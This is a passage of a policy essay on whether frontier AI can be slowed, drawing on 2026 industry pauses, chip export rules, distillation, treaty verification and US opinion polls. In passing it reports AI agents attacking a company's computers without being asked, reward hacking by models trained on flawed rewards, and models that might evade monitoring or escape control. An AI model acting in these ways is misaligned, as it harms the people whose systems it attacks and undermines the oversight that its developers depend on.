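Nine cases are also too few to separate one cause from another, and none of the collections is a fair sample. Maas thinks that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they cancelled. People may also decide afterwards that a cancelled project would never have worked, even if its backers had believed in it. But researchers who look for restraint will also include projects that ended for ordinary reasons, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, which raised safety concerns but were also expensive and not very useful. A ban that people evade in secret also looks like a success until somebody defects and reveals the violations, as the biological weapons treaty did for over a decade.

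Nobody knows how many times people have seriously tried to hold back a technology, so nobody can calculate how often they succeed. A list of 160 cases and a list of failed bans show that restraint happens but doesn't always work, not how likely it is for AI.

Maas does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. Technologies that a country gave up on its own often had a distant and uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge or a hostile public. These features are weak or absent in AI, where companies can sell each new model. AI Impacts likewise noted that geoengineering norms took hold while the field was tiny, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. The best explanation for the restraint on geoengineering also doesn't apply to AI, because the owners of AI expect to keep much of its value.

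However, AI as a whole may be the wrong thing to compare. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, six short case studies of protest, concluded that general-purpose technologies are a flawed guide to restraining AI development. Societies have banned particular poisons and weapons, though they never voted on whether to have chemistry or electricity. A law that limited only the training of more capable systems would have more in common with the successful cases, because existing models would remain available as partial substitutes for the ones it delayed. It would also restrict something nobody has built yet, which Heninger thinks is easier.

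Such a law would depend on detection, as the 1963 treaty did. AI Impacts pointed out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a model can look like one updating a search engine. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes gathering all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also restrict research, and cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear topics secret by default. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb three years later, though much of the information its spies passed on had left Los Alamos before the law existed.

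History is also a mixed guide to how much a country would lose by waiting. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. A few inventors got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology. He thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI. He makes an exception for an AI that improved itself so fast that a small lead became overwhelming, but he expects that anyone who built one would lose control of it. He was sceptical of such rapid self-improvement when he wrote. People who now expect it have more reason to fear coming second, but also more reason to fear that whoever comes first will lose control.

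Nuclear power is a less reassuring precedent for anyone who wants to prevent AI permanently. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces roughly half as much waste. But AI Impacts warned that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough to prevent a disaster. Such rules could still delay the first such system, which would be worthwhile if people used the time to make it safer.

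## Whether frontier AI can be slowed: the industry in 2025 and 2026

Slowing AI can mean stopping it, so that nobody builds systems beyond some level; delaying it, so that the same systems arrive later; or steering it, by changing who builds the systems and which safeguards come first, whether or not the timing changes. In 2026 the US government and several AI companies tried to slow parts of the industry. These attempts offer a more direct test of whether AI can be slowed than the history of other technologies does.

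### What frontier models depend on

Very few companies can build frontier models. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with models close to the best American ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that three to five US companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company now could too. Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have since come close.

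These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over any of the three can affect AI development almost everywhere.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips run agents better. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, owned by Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI put the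 power of the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Nobody can build a large AI data center in secret, and officials usually have to approve its power supply. But chips already installed are harder to control than new ones. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, developers could still train new models on the chips they own, so a limit on chip sales would slow progress without stopping it.

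### How closely the followers follow

Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to remarks by Amodei in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, one American company dropping out would delay frontier AI by a few months at most. If all the American companies stopped, Chinese companies would reach today's frontier within about a year at their present pace.

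Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers can't withdraw them after release. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for a month, first among these models. A rule can still affect future open-weight models, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Trailing AI developers stay close to the leaders partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimated the cost in *What I learned this week*. If capturing most of what a frontier model can do takes a trillion tokens (word fragments), then at $25 per million tokens it would cost $25 million. Patel had no idea whether a trillion was the right number, but even $250 million would be small for a leading AI company. Developers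 try to protect their models by hiding the reasoning behind each answer, but customers can get round this by asking the model to write its reasoning elsewhere. Developers also can't hide the edits an agent makes to files on a customer's computer.

Distillation makes it hard to keep a lead, but a company that relies on copying needs someone else to build the model first. Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on it. According to a US official cited in Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies thought it was one factor among several. If Washington is right, that supports the commenter Larks's suggestion that an American pause would slow China too.

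### Slowing a rival on purpose

The US government already acts as if AI can be slowed, at least in China. It restricts exports of advanced chips, and Chinese companies responded by renting those chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reported that the new rules led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia.

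Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). If each release brings the same improvement and Moonshot starts nine months behind the leaders, it would be fifteen months behind after one year at half speed and twenty-one months behind after two.

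That estimate may be too high. Moonshot wants the rule lifted, so it has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and smuggled or Chinese-made chips could fill part of the gap. But even half that delay would matter in an industry where people count leads in months.

The policy of withholding chips from Chinese companies is awkward for anyone in Washington who says that AI can't be slowed. If it holds those companies back, a limit on chips could hold American companies back too. American officials can consistently say that they can slow Chinese companies but don't want to slow American ones, which is a preference about who leads.

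### The companies ask for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two developments had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) might greatly reduce the risk.

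He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In The New Indian Express, Sinha counted four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

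The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and to restrict chipmaking equipment and unauthorised distillation.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. Google's position was less clear. Garekar listed Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, among the supporters, while Outlook India reported that the company was not endorsing a slowdown. Both reports may be true, because Hassabis could support a slowdown without the company's agreement.

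Sinha remarked that these endorsements were easy to make, because none named a rate. By his account, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator by calling Trump in August and arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

Trump refused and called the danger "a hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told companies that were scared of their own models to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the main commitments, none of which limits the speed of AI development. In *Trump's AI "constitution"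 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Two companies did roughly what Sacks had suggested. On 30 November OpenAI wrote in a post that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It did not say in the post how long the pause lasted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents.

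Hours before that post, Anthropic had announced its own delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research projects continued, and the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models.

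In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for laws to control its pace, including a much longer waiting period.

### A dispute about what to limit

OpenAI's post of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The post left open who would enforce these rules. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

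They wanted to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on its own computer code, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what the new abilities will be, which is why he wants to agree on a limit beforehand. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify what developers must achieve before going further, or who would check.

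Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, replied to OpenAI's proposed AI "speed limit" on 4 December that limits based on perplexity alone would restrict the wrong models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index of capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
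| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks after pretraining and rewarded for success. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that flawed rewards can train a model to get high scores instead of doing what people want. He preferred a combination of measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

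Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, which makes perplexity more informative about 2026 than about 2024. Neither company disputed that there should be limits, but they can't verify a limit until they agree on what to measure.

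### Whether rivals followed, overtook or waited

Google did not slow its releases. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI and Anthropic imitated each other mainly in openness. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and Anthropic published its pretraining scores twelve days after OpenAI published its own. This fits Amodei's belief in a "race to the top". He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race in both capability and safety by racing to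 lead in both.

There is no clear case of a company slowing down because a rival had. OpenAI had its own security problems, and it complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Anthropic said its delay was a precaution unrelated to any incident.

It is too early to know whether Google will gain from Anthropic's delay, since the model that Anthropic postponed would probably have appeared in 2027. An earlier delay is more informative. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, nevertheless ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first that November. This is only one case, and a company that holds back a release can still use the model in its own research.

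Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubted that the new delay cost Anthropic anything. The company had already disclosed the delay in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, two major releases had gone ahead that autumn, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may explain only part of the rise.

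In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain (Lifland, 2026). In Lifland's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

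These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. A company that starts one training run later can use the time to prepare a better run, whereas a waiting period slows the use of each model to build the next.

### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. The company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The prospectus is some evidence, because misleading investors carries legal risk, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want more.

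Outsiders can learn a good deal about chips, power and buildings from sales records, electricity use and satellite images, but they can't see what the chips are doing. Sinha compared this with SALT, the arms talks that limited American and Soviet missiles from 1972. Satellites can't measure how fast AI is improving itself the way they could count missiles.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm both that a developer is using its chips as it declares and that it has no undeclared work or hidden sites. The chips could keep records of what they run, or devices on the cables between chips could check the data that passes. Inspectors could also estimate a site's total computing from its electricity use, rerun samples of the declared work, and check whether the declared amounts add up to the total.

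Three more methods depend on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Governments could start on these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably evade the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially.

A treaty would also need a rule that inspectors can apply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking that chips aren't being used for large training runs, because people don't yet understand the dangers well enough to ban dangerous development directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Their agreement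 would limit research as well as the scale of training.

Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, which makes such rules harder to enforce. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, could do that much computing in a little over three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2. A site of that size is still a large industrial building within the range that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to cover, but a government could hide it more easily than a giant data centre. Reinforcement learning also makes enforcement harder, because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which looks similar to serving customers.

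Embedded evaluators could confirm much that satellites miss, including when a training run began, whether staff kept to the 14-day wait, and whether published figures were right. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate two figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026): Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, and safety work received 6 per cent of the computing used for that research and development in one week of July.

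METR, an independent evaluator, investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. But Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

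Sinha objected that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators, signs their contracts and keeps a narrow power to redact. He also cited Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A law could have a public body appoint and pay the evaluators instead, but placing them inside a Chinese laboratory would still require China's consent.

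### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Garekar reported that China's government rejected any slowdown in September, even as it updated its own safety rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion is understandable, since the plan asked China to cooperate on safety while America denied it chips. At a summit in New Delhi that month, President Xi Jinping instead called for open-source sharing and mentioned a global pact on AI governance, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*.

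After Trump and Xi met in late September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

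Neither meeting is known to have limited how fast anyone develops AI. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen talks. A reporting channel is still a useful start. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban treaty less than two months later, though they had been negotiating the ban for nearly five years.

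### How much time a slowdown could gain

The attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026 were all delays or changes in how companies work. Nobody with the power to stop it tried to, so the year's events can't show whether stopping is possible. Leading companies showed that they can postpone training, share sensitive figures and give outsiders access when they choose to. The events also suggest that a government can delay companies that depend on foreign chips.

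Lifland doubts that short delays are enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably need a deal with China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that Washington was serious. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

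Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, but by his own figures the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even a one-year delay would therefore require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. If losing all remote access to the chips halved the speed of Chinese companies, American companies could halve theirs and stay just as far ahead in capability. Two years of progress would then take four, a delay of two years without a treaty. But this calculation rests on one company's reported estimate of how losing that access would affect it.

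## What legislators, researchers and the public believe

A slowdown long enough to matter would need governments to act, and officials who think nobody can slow AI are unlikely to try. The idea that AI will be built regardless is therefore partly self-fulfilling, so it matters who believes it. The idea came up in the US Senate within six months of ChatGPT's release.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

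*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The recordings run about 15 hours and include testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach first classified the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then coded the testimony statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines, grouping them into broad themes and writing memos on shared ideas about AI. She found some ideas that relied on older beliefs about progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, which is unsurprising because she was looking for them.

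According to Leach, industry witnesses repeatedly made three claims, which senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is unavoidable, and that the American companies building it advance American values. She writes that witnesses "frequently" presented AI as unavoidable but doesn't give a count.

She quotes two of them. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. His argument applies to existing AI, not to more capable models that nobody has trained yet. Altman is a weaker example. Leach concedes that he never called AI inevitable, but infers that he believes it because he described a choice between giving society time to adjust to AI and building a "super powerful AI system in secret". He may only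 have been defending OpenAI's habit of releasing products early.

Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, also said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. He said it two hearings before Dally did, so he can't have got the idea from Dally's testimony. Leach shows that senators and industry witnesses shared the idea, but not that the senators got it from the witnesses.

Leach's main example of the belief influencing a legislator is Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. At the second hearing, in July 2023, he told people who wanted to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold and few law enforcers to prevent crimes. Two of the three witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.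 Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. She concludes that his belief in inevitability led him to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

She is right about the pause, which Blumenthal dismissed with a prediction, without arguing whether it would be desirable. But his comparison suggests that the rush was unstoppable because nobody was enforcing rules, and Congress can write rules. That September he and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that developers of advanced AI should need a licence. So Blumenthal still supported regulation after he gave up on a pause, much as Amodei did in January 2026.

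Leach also noticed a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet warned that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. They could reply that AI is inevitable but America's lead is fragile, which would make their claim one about China rather than about technology. Dally did talk about preserving the US lead.

### Governments and manifestos

The idea extends beyond American senators. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Each government used this claim to argue for its own leadership and investment.

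Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos from three camps that disagree about almost everything else. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, celebrates faster technological growth and treats regulators as an obstacle. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on harm to marginalised communities and defends the right to refuse to build a technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, social values, view of science and account of how much power people have over AI.

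Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe unless governments agree on a global "off switch". Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but treats free markets as the only route to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp treats one future as certain unless people adopt its remedy, and that this leaves little room for more modest policies that governments could adjust as they learn.

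But two of the three manifestos call for people to change AI's course. They describe what will happen unless people act, which contradicts the premise that it will happen whatever people do. The comparison also covers only one text per camp, which the researchers chose for its prominence, so it can't show how common any of these beliefs are.

### What Americans say they want

The most quoted figure on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading short descriptions of the main terms, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. In the institute's full report,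 30 per cent chose "never", so roughly 34 per cent would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable.

Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, its president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95 per cent includes the roughly 31 per cent of respondents who chose neither a halt nor the fastest possible development.

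Roussel and colleagues wrote that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64 per cent figure. In that poll, from May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but the question was about danger, not policy. A newer Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, included a question about slowing down AI. It was one of several polls that followed the AI executives' appeal in September 2026. Politico commissioned another, which The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarised a third, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents a wider range of answers.

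| Poll, September 2026 | Sample of US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064, online | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue unabated? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140, from a randomly recruited panel | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
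| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | National sample | Which of four options for US companies comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

People who want AI to develop more slowly clearly outnumber those who want it to speed up. Support for stopping development varies between polls. It was 30 per cent when Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 48 per cent when Politico offered only a pause or no action, and 64 per cent when the Future of Life Institute asked about an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

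An earlier poll shows the same effect within one survey, as a ban seems to be popular mainly when the alternative is no rules at all. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,228 people to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. They preferred the ban by 48 per cent to 18. But 73 per cent chose mandatory safety measures and government approval before release when another question offered that option.

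Many Americans wanted AI development to slow down before the alarms of September 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in August 2023, 72 per cent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC found almost the same share seven months later. Republicans are less worried than Democrats about the pace (54 per cent against 76 in the AP-NORC poll), but the parties are closer on regulation. In August 2026, 57 per cent of Republicans and 62 per cent of Democrats wanted strict rules, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026)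 survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Expecting AI and wanting rules anyway

Few pollsters ask whether anyone can stop AI. The Future of Life Institute came closest by asking people what they expected to happen. Very few thought superhuman AI would never arrive. Some expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it, but a majority thought somebody would build it. Half expected companies to develop less advanced, "expert-level" AI with minimal safeguards.

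In the same survey, 73 per cent wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If half expect AI to come with minimal safeguards, then at least 23 per cent of the sample must expect this and still want heavy regulation.

Many Americans also accept something like the capacity premise. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults polled in May 2026 said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, though they may still think the government could do so. Yet 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI down.

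Resignation may still affect what people do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that he had no way to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." Someone who feels that way might tell a pollster that AI should slow down but never write to a senator about it.

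Researchers would have to show a random half of a sample the claim that AI will be built regardless, then compare the two halves, to learn whether it weakens support for regulation. An ordinary poll can't distinguish the claim's effect from existing differences between people who believe it and people who don't. In a related experiment, the research centre GovAI (2019) gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. It asked them about military spending and cooperation with China, but not about rules for AI companies. On average, respondents mildly supported both policies.

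### What AI researchers expect

Roussel and colleagues used a 2023 survey of AI researchers to estimate the risk of disaster. More than a third of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The researchers were also told to assume that science would continue without disruption, so their forecasts don't account for the effect of a strict treaty.

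### What a majority can change

Political will helps determine whether, when and how companies build AI, and polls suggest that American politicians who wanted to slow it down would have voters behind them. But people sacrifice nothing by telling a pollster that they support a pause. Most respondents to Quinnipiac's poll wanted slower development even though the question mentioned it as a drawback. A harder question would ask whether they would accept a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent called AI bad for society but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, which hints at how difficult that choice could be.

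Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 per cent wanted the industry to do it, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. A majority that can't tell which candidate would slow AI down has little power over a small industry with clear goals.

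Proponents of the inevitability argument have a stronger reply, which is that American voters can't bind China. In August 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that China would race ahead if America slowed down. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

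Much of the public takes this argument seriously. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most wanted AI to slow down but also thought that America must develop it faster than China. When asked to choose, most people put caution first. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the world. In the Fox News survey, about eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured speed to stay ahead of countries like China.

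But respondents gave their answers while America was ahead. A president who slowed down alone could quickly lose their support if Chinese models took the lead, and Beijing would know that. American opinion is therefore better evidence that voters would accept an agreement with China than that they would put up with a long pause without one, and it can't show whether China's leaders would sign.

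## Trials that compare AI with human decision-makers

According to the decision premise, AI will make better decisions than the officials who would restrain it, which would be a reason not to let them restrain it. Researchers can test part of this premise by giving people and AI systems the same problems and counting the mistakes each makes.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing simple formulas with human experts before modern AI existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as which students would do well or which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more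 accurate on average. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the analysis.

Formulas outperform people largely because they are consistent. Two doctors may weigh the same symptoms differently, and so may one doctor on two different days. But a formula uses only the facts its designers included. Meehl imagined one that correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema on most Friday nights. If the man has just broken his leg, someone who knows this can make a better prediction than the formula.

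### Forecasting world events

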